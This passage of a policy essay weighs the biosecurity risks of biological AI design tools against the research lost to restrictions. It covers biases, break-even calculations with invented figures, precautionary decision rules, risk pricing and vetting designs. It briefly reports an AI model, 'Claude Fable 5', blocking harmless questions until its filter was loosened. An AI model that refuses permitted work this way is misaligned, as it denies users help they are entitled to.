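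An analyst can take these concerns seriously without counting them twice. If the estimate of deaths already includes very large pandemics, their size doesn't justify giving those deaths extra weight. Estimates usually don't account for lack of consent, so an analyst who thinks it matters could add weight for it, but should state how much. If a restriction averts 250 pandemic deaths and causes 330 others, the two sides are equal when each pandemic death counts as 1.32 ordinary deaths, so even a modest extra weight for dread can change the result.

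### Other errors that favour restriction

#### Neglect of probability

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found that people took much less account of probability when the outcome was frightening. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock, which *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* says was described to them as short and painful but not dangerous. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a possible loss of $20, the medians were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance.

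Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotions lead governments to neglect how likely a harm is. In one of his experiments with Zeckhauser, law students at Harvard and the University of Chicago stated how much they would pay to remove a tiny cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question described the cancer vividly, a tenfold difference in the risk did not affect their answers.

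This error exaggerates small risks and makes partial protection look less valuable than it is. The answers about shocks imply that reducing the chance from 99% to 1% was worth only $3, while removing the last 1% was worth $7. A government that reasoned this way would prefer a total ban on a tool to a cheap safeguard that removed most of the danger.

The evidence for this bias is mixed. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred cash to a kiss from a film star when either was certain, but the kiss when the chance of either was small. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that a large project in 2018 found a very small effect in the opposite direction. That project tested attractive prizes, not shocks, but in *A shocking experiment* (2007), people who chose between lotteries with real shocks weighted probabilities much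 as other people do when they might lose money.

A reader can test an argument for a restriction by supposing that the catastrophe is 100 times less likely. If the argument seems just as strong, it probably depends on the horror of the outcome and not its probability.

#### Identified victims

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid students $5 to fill in a survey, then let them donate some of it to a charity. Students who read about one hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people gave $1.17.

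People harmed by a delay in research are usually statistical victims, so this bias could lead an analyst to undervalue them. But FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* reports that a 2024 replication found no effect. An analyst therefore shouldn't try to correct for the bias by multiplying the research loss by 2.4, the ratio of the two donations.

Nobody can yet identify the victims of a future pandemic or most of the patients that research might help. A side may get more sympathy if it can describe a particular person, such as a patient waiting for a drug or a character in an attack scenario. An analyst can avoid this bias by leaving such stories out of the comparison or including one for each side.

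#### The invisible graveyard

Regulators can expect public blame for approving a harmful drug, but probably not for approving a good one late. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said he couldn't find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. Critics such as the economist Alex Tabarrok say patients who die waiting for approval are buried in an "invisible graveyard".

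The imbalance is weaker when patients know what they are missing. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. Few patients could organise a similar protest against restrictions on an AI tool, because they can't know that a drug nobody designed would have helped them.

In AI, however, blame can favour the other side. When Claude Fable 5 blocked harmless questions, users complained immediately, and Anthropic loosened the filter within about two months. An attack that the filter prevented would have produced no complaints. A developer may therefore hear more about too much caution than too little, at least until something goes wrong. To check for this bias, a reader can ask who would be blamed for each kind of mistake and whether the decision-maker has any record of the harm from delay.

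### Errors that favour openness

#### Disbelief in what has never happened

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among people who read a description of the options, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to learn about the options by pressing two buttons and seeing the results. Most people in the second group pressed the buttons too few times to get a good idea of how often the large loss occurred.

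A biologist who has worked for 30 years without a serious accident may underestimate the risk of one. If the risk were 1% a year, 74% of 30-year careers would still be free of serious accidents. Someone who reads detailed attack scenarios may instead give rare events too much weight. Biosecurity specialists and laboratory scientists can therefore disagree about a risk partly because they learned about it in different ways.

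A reader should check whether an analysis treats the absence of past catastrophes as proof of safety. The analyst should instead calculate how high the risk could be before that record would be surprising.

#### Insensitivity to the number of deaths

In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004), people said how much they would donate after a team had saved either one panda or four. When dots represented the animals, the average donation rose from about $12 for one to $22 for four. When people saw pictures of the pandas, the average was about $19 for both. Hsee and Rottenstreich distinguish valuing by calculation, in which the number matters throughout, from valuing by feeling, in which it matters much less.

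If an analyst feels that a pandemic with 100 million deaths is only slightly worse than one with a million, they will undervalue a restriction that prevents the larger one. They may also spend too much effort on small incidents. To check for this bias, they can multiply the death toll by ten and see whether their estimate of the restriction's benefit rises in proportion. If it doesn't, they should explain why.

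#### Over-optimism about new technology

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

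Newer tools are much better, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to AI in 2026. The gap between what users believed and what happened still matters, because many claims about biological tools, including Anthropic's claim of a tenfold speedup in parts of drug design, come from users or developers. Timed comparisons deserve more weight than users' impressions.

#### Scientists' stake in their own work

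Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave people the file from a real lawsuit over a road accident and assigned them to play the injured person or the defendant. Everyone predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When people knew their role before they read the file, those playing the injured person predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the defendant. When they learned their role only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900.

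These people had held their roles for less than an hour. A scientist who has spent 20 years on a method has a much larger stake in it, and may read ambiguous evidence as a sign that the method is useful and safe. Someone who has spent 20 years warning about pandemics has a similar stake, and may read the same evidence as a sign of danger. Both kinds of expert may still be needed to find the flaws in an estimate, as the flu dispute showed. A reader can ask whether they wrote down, before they saw the data, what evidence would change their minds.

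### Whether restricting or releasing counts as the act

Most people show omission bias, judging harm they cause by acting more severely than equal harm they allow. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could kill some children. Anyone who wanted to minimise deaths should have accepted a vaccine that killed up to nine in 10,000. Many refused at that level, and those who did would tolerate only about five deaths on average, half the risk from the disease.

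Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, can favour either side, depending on what people see as the act. A developer with an unreleased model sees releasing it as the act, so deaths from misuse seem worse than deaths from slower research. A government considering a ban on a widely used tool sees the ban as the act, so deaths from slower research seem worse.

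Suppose a tool would save 70 lives a year through research and cause 100 deaths a year through misuse. Someone who counts each death caused by an act as two would oppose releasing it, because the 100 deaths would count as 200. If the tool were already in use and a ban could still prevent the misuse, the same person would oppose the ban, because the 70 deaths caused by losing the research would count as 140, against the 100 prevented. They would also oppose both the release and the ban if the tool saved 100 lives and caused 70 deaths. In each case they would favour the status quo, although only one of the two outcomes minimises deaths.

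Some philosophers think that causing a death is worse than allowing one, in which case giving it extra weight is not an error. But they still need a reason to count the ban or the release as the act that causes deaths, particularly since a third person would commit any attack. An analyst can reveal the problem by describing the same choice twice, first as whether to restrict an available tool and then as whether to release a restricted one. The recommendation should be the same both times if only the description has changed.

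### Which remedies work

#### Using the same unit on both sides

An analyst who compares "a potential pandemic" with "some inconvenience to researchers" has nearly decided the question before giving any numbers, as has one who compares "life-saving cures" with "hypothetical misuse". Expressing both sides as expected deaths or QALYs per year makes the probabilities and the numbers of victims harder to ignore. The panda experiment gives this remedy some support, since people responded more to the number of animals when they saw dots instead of pictures.

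Warning people about a bias may be less effective. Small and colleagues taught some of their students that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. Donations for the girl fell to $1.36, but donations for the statistical victims stayed almost the same, at $1.26. The lesson reduced the inconsistency by making people less generous to the girl. An analyst who learns about dread could similarly lower their estimate of a pandemic's harm without looking any harder for patients harmed by delay.

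Measuring benefits and risks in a common unit also doesn't correct biased estimates. An analyst who dislikes a tool can overstate its risk in QALYs as easily as in words.

#### Using separate estimators

If one feeling affects both judgements, one group could estimate the risks and another the benefits. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, 33 people rated the risks of the 30 activities and another 42 rated the benefits. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.07. In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, the same Australian students rated both, and the correlation between the average ratings was −0.75 even without time pressure.

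The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. The studies used different items and scales, and Fox-Glassman and Weber told each group to ignore the other side. Nobody appears to have tested the method on experts assessing a biological AI tool.

Who makes the estimates also matters. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Risks* describes a survey of 1,275 white and 217 nonwhite Americans about environmental health risks. White men, on average, judged the risks to be much smaller and more acceptable than everyone else did. Two separate teams of similar people could therefore share a bias.

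Separate teams may also make inconsistent assumptions, for example about how easily researchers and attackers could find substitutes. Someone outside both teams should compare their assumptions before combining the results.

Asking people to argue against themselves may also help. In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock and colleagues asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. An analyst could do the same by writing down the best reasons to halve or double each important input.

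#### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect a bias towards the status quo. The test is to ask someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is close to the best one, and they should be able to explain why.

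The test suits the new American policy on DNA screening, which covers orders of 50 or more nucleotides. Suppose an official opposes lowering the threshold to 30, because suppliers would flag more harmless orders, and also opposes raising it to 200, because attackers could order a dangerous sequence in short pieces. The official should explain why the best balance is near 50, ideally by estimating how many more false positives a threshold of 30 would cause and how many more attackers could evade screening with a threshold of 200.

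American guidance in 2024 set the initial threshold at 200 and planned a later reduction to 50. Someone who opposed that reduction in 2024 and now opposes a return to 200 may simply prefer whatever rule is in force. They may also have learned something in between, or object to the cost of changing suppliers' software twice. That cost is a legitimate reason, but it would have to exceed the total benefits of a better threshold over the years it was in use.

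The test works less well when only one of the changes is reversible. A developer that offers a design tool only to vetted users might oppose both stricter vetting and the release of the model's weights. It could undo stricter vetting a month later, but it could never recall the weights. The developer can therefore demand much stronger evidence to release the weights than to tighten the vetting without being inconsistent, even if it isn't sure the present rules are best.

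## Choosing when the numbers are weak

Nobody knows how much restricting any one biological design tool would lower the risk of a catastrophe, but officials and developers still have to decide whether to do it. In a break-even analysis, an analyst calculates how large the reduction in risk would have to be to justify the restriction, then judges whether a reduction that large is plausible, which is easier than estimating the actual reduction.

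### A genome model behind vetted access

Suppose a developer has trained a new genome model. It can publish the weights now, or spend two years offering the model only to users whose identity and workplace it has checked. All inputs in this example are illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who would use the model | 20,000 | – |
| Slowdown from vetting | 2% | 400 researcher-years a year |
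| Length of the restriction | 2 years | 800 researcher-years |
| Cost of a researcher-year | $150,000 | $120 million |
| Social value of each dollar of research | $5 | $600 million |
| Share of the loss that researchers recover with other tools | Half | $300 million |

The restriction breaks even when

*cut in the probability of catastrophe = research cost / harm of the catastrophe*

If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the restriction has to cut its probability by $300 million divided by $10 trillion, or 3 in 100,000. Suppose there is a 2% chance that people cause such a catastrophe within the two years. The restriction then has to remove 0.15% of that risk, lowering it from 2% to 1.997%.

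Anyone judging the restriction against so low a hurdle should ask whether it would affect the risk at all. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, the reduction is close to zero and the $300 million buys almost nothing. Supporters should be able to describe a route from this model to a catastrophe and say which step the vetting would block. The 0.15% reduction also has to be net of any risk that attackers restore by switching to other tools. If they can restore four-fifths of what the vetting removes, the vetting has to remove 0.75% to begin with.

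The judge should also be wary because so many other measures would pass the same test. A hundred restrictions of this size would cost $30 billion and would together have to remove 15% of the risk. Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify adopting a restriction, which should first be compared with cheaper ones.

If the research benefits are 100 times larger, the cost rises to $30 billion, and this one restriction has to remove 15% of the risk to justify that cost. Such a large figure is plausible. A 20% slowdown and a social return of $50 per dollar would be enough to reach it, and $50 is the bottom of the range RAND used for DNA screening.

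Here the judge should ask for evidence of how much of the total risk comes from this one model. If vetting stops half of the misuse, it is justified only if the model accounts for 30% of the total, which includes laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected industry-wide AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening together to cut the risk by about two-thirds. Vetting the users of one genome model would have to achieve more than a fifth of that reduction. An exceptional model might meet this standard, but its opponents would need laboratory evidence, not just a plausible story. The judge should also ask who measured the slowdown, because an error in that measurement matters a great deal here.

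The next table varies the size and probability of the catastrophe. A two-year risk of 0.6% matches the same experts' baseline of 0.3% a year.

| Harm | Two-year risk | Share of risk to remove if research loss is $300 million | Share to remove if it is $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 2% | 0.15% | 15% |
| $10 trillion | 0.6% | 0.5% | 50% |
| $2 trillion | 2% | 0.75% | 75% |
| $2 trillion | 0.6% | 2.5% | More than all of it |

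Even a small effect would justify the restriction in every row at the lower cost, but the restriction is hard to defend outside the first row at the higher cost.

### What break-even analysis can settle

American regulators have used the method for years. Sunstein (2014), who had run the White House office that reviews new regulations, recommends it in *The Limits of Quantification* for rules whose benefits an agency can't quantify. One of his examples is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could put a value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. For the benefits to match the cost, the unquantified ones had to be worth at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department pointed out that the victims were often very young children, some run over by their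 own parents, and issued the rule.

Sunstein describes three ways to keep such a judgement from being arbitrary. An agency can set upper or lower bounds on the unknown benefit. It can look for a similar benefit that already has an accepted value, such as the value of a statistical life. If it can do neither, it can state what information is missing and what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. For the genome model, the agency might say that vetting is justified if the model accounts for at least 0.3% of the risk and vetting stops half of its misuse, which would let critics dispute either figure.

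Sunstein (2024) explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that upper and lower bounds can settle a decision even if nobody can say which value between them is most likely. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. Suppose biosecurity experts agree that vetting would remove between 1% and 10% of the risk. Vetting is then worthwhile if the lost research is worth $300 million, but not if it is worth $30 billion. But a range of 0.1% to 20% would not settle either case, and for most biological tools a realistic range is probably at least that wide.

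Leaving out an unknown quantity is worse than giving it a wide range. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2011) criticises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental reviews because it couldn't quantify the risk. In effect, the commission counted the risk as zero. An official who ignores lost research because no one has measured it makes the same mistake.

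### Four decision rules

When the bounds are too wide to settle a case, the choice depends on which decision rule the judge accepts.

#### Expected value

Someone who follows expected value uses their best estimate of each quantity, however rough. If they estimate that vetting removes 1% of the risk, the expected harm averted is 1% × 2% × $10 trillion, or $2 billion. That is more than $300 million and less than $30 billion, so the rule gives a clear answer in both versions of the example.

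Choosing the policy with the fewest expected deaths is attractive because it gives equal weight to a patient who dies waiting for a drug and a person who dies in a pandemic. A government that followed this rule across many decisions, with unbiased estimates, would save more lives on average than one that favoured either group.

The best guess may have no basis. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because the analyst has no reason to think that they are. Expected value is also very sensitive to how the analyst values the worst outcomes. If an analyst counts future generations and raises the harm from $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion, the $30 billion restriction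 again has to remove only 0.15% of the risk to justify its cost.

#### Avoiding the worst case

Precautionary rules are meant to work without probabilities. Under the version called maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. The first ends in either winning $100 or being shot, and the second in either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the shooting is, the second gamble looks wiser.

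Gardiner doesn't think that maximin suits every decision. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he reserves it for cases that meet three conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little about the gains that caution gives up.
- The riskier option could end in a result that hardly anyone could accept.

He adds that the threat has to be realistic. Jeroen Hopster notes that another philosopher calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement".

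The argument is strong within those limits. The genome model meets the first condition fairly well and the third completely, if there is a credible route to a pandemic. Whether it meets the second depends on how much research would be lost. A society might barely notice losing $300 million of research over two years, but a $30 billion loss could include treatments that many patients are waiting for.

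The most common objection is that caution has a worst case too. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each one creates some risk. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that the remedy may itself lead to catastrophe (quoted in the student essay *Final paper for PHIL321*). For example, vetting could keep a genome model from the one laboratory that would have used it to stop a natural pandemic.

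Defenders reply that few people hold the version Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This answers the charge of paralysis, but whoever applies the rule then has to compare how plausible two catastrophes are, which requires a rough form of the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid. For the genome model, misuse seems a more direct route to catastrophe than a missing vaccine, since vaccine developers could pass the vetting. The comparison would be less clear if the restriction had no exception for them.

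Two past arguments for precaution should also make people careful about relying on it. Gardiner thought maximin suited genetically modified crops, and Elster thought it suited nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. In each case the worst outcome was easy to imagine, and the benefits lost through caution turned out to be larger than they had seemed.

Sunstein doesn't reject maximin. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by avoiding it. An official can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

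#### A cap on acceptable risk

A regulator could instead set a maximum risk and forbid anything that exceeds it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme form of this rule, formulated by Martin Peterson, which forbids any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. Taken literally, it would rule out both publishing the genome model and restricting it. A usable cap has to allow some risk. For example, a regulator could forbid any tool that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people.

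A cap protects people who would bear the risk without having agreed to it, however much the researchers stand to gain. It also removes the need to estimate the value of the research, which is often harder to estimate than the risk. And developers would know the standard in advance.

A cap on the risk each tool may add is the same for a model that might lead to a cure for malaria and a model that nobody needs, even though more important research justifies more risk. Regulators would also need an absolute estimate of each tool's risk to enforce the cap. If the model in the example increased a yearly risk of 1% by just one hundredth of its value, it would exceed the cap tenfold, but no laboratory trial could distinguish that increase from one a tenth as large, which would meet the cap. The risks from separate tools also add up, so 57 tools that each added the maximum would together add about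 1 in 1,750 a year.

The problem of trade-offs goes beyond choosing a number. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved several results showing that two plausible versions of the principle are difficult to combine with a willingness to accept any catastrophic risk for the sake of ordinary goods. Nearly everyone accepts some such risk, for example by allowing air travel during flu season.

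#### The value of waiting

The fourth rule depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer can lift a restriction later, but it can't recall published weights. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, cites this irreversibility as a reason to take special care with open-weight models. Restricting first keeps both options available, which is valuable in itself if the developer will learn something in the meantime.

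Some more invented numbers show how large that value can be. Suppose that, compared with keeping the model restricted forever, publishing it would add $2 billion to the value of research. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, publishing it would also do $12 billion of expected harm, equivalent to a 0.12% chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe.

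- If the developer publishes now, the expected gain is $2 billion minus 10% of $12 billion, or $800 million.
- If it waits two years, tests the model and publishes only if it is harmless, it gives up $300 million of the research value. The expected gain is 90% of $1.7 billion, or $1.53 billion.

Publishing now does more good than harm on average, but waiting for the tests is worth almost twice as much. Waiting is the better choice if the tests would catch at least three in ten dangerous models and raise no false alarms.

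If nobody runs any tests, however, the developer knows no more after two years than it did at the start, so it publishes anyway and has lost $300 million by waiting. Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it. Sunstein adds that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes the losses from delay hard to calculate. The argument for waiting also fails if another developer publishes an equivalent model, because the harm will then happen whatever the first developer does.

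Restrictions are also harder to reverse than they look. A developer can loosen a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but some losses from the delay are permanent. Patients may have died, doctoral students may have chosen other subjects, and a laboratory that dropped a project may have spent the money on something else. Several years after the American restriction on stem-cell funding, universities outside the top 25 had only partly recovered. Vetting also tends to persist, because an organisation that employs people to vet users has a reason to continue. These losses are usually much smaller than those from a pandemic, so the case for restricting first is still stronger when a model is new and has a credible route to mass harm.

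### Making researchers pay for the risk

When an activity endangers other people, economists usually recommend charging for the danger. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed this for research such as the disputed bird-flu experiments. An independent body would estimate a project's expected harm in money, and the project's budget would include that sum. The scientists who review grant applications would then compare the project's merit with its full cost to society. They already make such comparisons routinely without putting a number on the benefits.

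A project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic would be charged $10 million. To win funding, a $1 million experiment with that risk would have to be as promising as $11 million of ordinary research. Safer methods would reduce the charge, which would give laboratories a financial reason to look for them.

A 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease shows the problem the proposal is meant to solve. The virus escaped from a British research site at Pirbright through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any one party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers paid for the damage.

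Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to price the risk. Governments could make laboratories liable for any accident, even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance. Insurers lose money if they set premiums too low and lose customers if they set them too high, so they would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately. Alternatively, a public body could assess the risk and charge laboratories for it. The charge would also cover deliberate misuse, for which a court could seldom establish who was liable. But officials have no profit motive to price the risk accurately and may come under political pressure.

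Both approaches have serious difficulties.

- **The losses are too large.** A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and bankrupt the largest insurers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect a cap on liability, but a laboratory that doesn't pay for harm above the cap has less reason to prevent it. American nuclear operators have had such a cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They now share liability for more than $10 billion beyond their individual insurance, which is about a thousandth of the harm in the genome-model example, and they don't have to set the money aside in advance.
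- **The price depends on the disputed estimate.** Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure for the flu experiments, a 0.01% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, implies a yearly charge of $1 billion. Fouchier's figure implies at most about $300.
- **Laboratories may hide accidents.** If a report raises the premium, staff have a reason not to file one. Insurers could be forbidden to raise premiums after a report, but then the price would reflect less of what they know.
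- **Research may move abroad.** Farquhar and colleagues think that many scientists would stay for the sake of working at leading laboratories, and suggest that journals could ask for proof of insurance before they publish certain papers.

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) acknowledge in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* that research budgets would have to rise to cover the charges, or less science would get done. They leave open who should receive the money, since a pandemic would harm people in every country.

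Charging for risk suits laboratories better than AI models. An experiment happens in one place and ends, but a published model can be copied indefinitely, so the charge would have to cover every future year at once. If publishing the genome model added 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, the charge would be $100 million for each year the model continued to add risk. A university group that trained its model for $10,000 could not pay that, and a court could not easily trace an attack to the group's download page. For models, a central charge seems more workable than insurance. It would work best for a developer that keeps the weights and can lower the charge by vetting users.

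### Designing a restriction that is easier to justify

The decision rules disagree most when a restriction is expensive and permanent. Officials can often avoid the disagreement by designing one that is neither.

#### Narrow scope

Suppose only 1,000 of the 20,000 researchers need the genome model's functions for viruses that infect people, and the developer restricts only those functions. Even if stricter checks slow these researchers by 10%, the research loss falls from $300 million to $75 million. If nearly all the danger comes from those functions, the protection hardly changes.

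Officials can draw a narrow boundary only if they know which abilities are dangerous. Rivera shows that computing power is a poor substitute for that knowledge. The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations. AlphaFold 3 took slightly more than that to train. RFdiffusion, which may be more hazardous because it designs new proteins, took about a five-hundredth as much as AlphaFold 3 and would have fallen below the threshold. Rivera wants federal agencies to define the abilities of concern first. For AI agents, *ABC-Bench* suggests blocking all users from getting help with evading DNA screening, while offering some other skills, such as running laboratory robots, at different levels of access.

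#### Vetted access

Vetting is less of a burden if scientists go through it only once. Rivera recommends a "passport" like that of All of Us, an American programme that holds people's genomes and medical records. Researchers take a course, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct, and their institution accepts responsibility for what they do. They can then start new projects without applying again for access to the data.

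An online interface can still prevent useful work, because researchers often want to train a model further on their own data, which normally requires having the weights. A secure computing service could let approved users do this without downloading the weights. Rivera suggests that the US national laboratories could host high-risk models for universities that can't afford to. Bloomfield and colleagues propose similar facilities for hazardous data, where staff could check results for dangerous sequences before releasing them.

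#### An expiry date

A restriction that ends after two years unless someone renews it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. The developer should write down at the start what would end the restriction early, such as tests that find no dangerous ability or the release of an equally capable open model.

But the rule should not automatically require the developer to publish the weights when the restriction expires, because that is the one step nobody can reverse. The developer could instead open the model to everyone through its own service and watch how people use it. Publishing the weights would be a separate decision, based on its own evidence.

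#### Measured false positives

A developer that measures how often it blocks harmless work can correct the cost estimate while the restriction is in force. If the slowdown turns out to be 8% instead of 2%, the research loss in the example rises to $1.2 billion, and the share of risk that vetting has to remove rises from 0.15% to 0.6%. The developer could also agree in advance to loosen the rules if the rate of blocked harmless work goes above a set limit.

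A developer that screens applicants should measure how often it refuses legitimate users and how often it approves dangerous ones, because it could eliminate the first error by approving everyone. *BioTIER* has a public tracker that measures both kinds of error for leading chatbots. Nothing similar appears to exist for biological design tools. Their developers could at least publish how long applicants wait for approval and how many applicants they reject in each field.

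#### Spending on defences

Some measures cost money but lower the risk without slowing any research. The proposed priorities that Chan and colleagues list include using AI to watch for new pathogens and validating new biosecurity technology faster.

Decision-makers can also compare the restriction with such measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending $300 million on early detection would reduce the harm of any pandemic by 1%. With a 2% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, that reduction would be worth $2 billion, the same as vetting that removes 1% of the risk. Detection would also help against attackers who used some other tool, whereas vetting works only against people who need this model. A government that had money for detection but lacked political support for restrictions could start with detection. If it could afford both, it would have to recalculate the break-even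 value for the second, because the first would leave slightly less harm to prevent.
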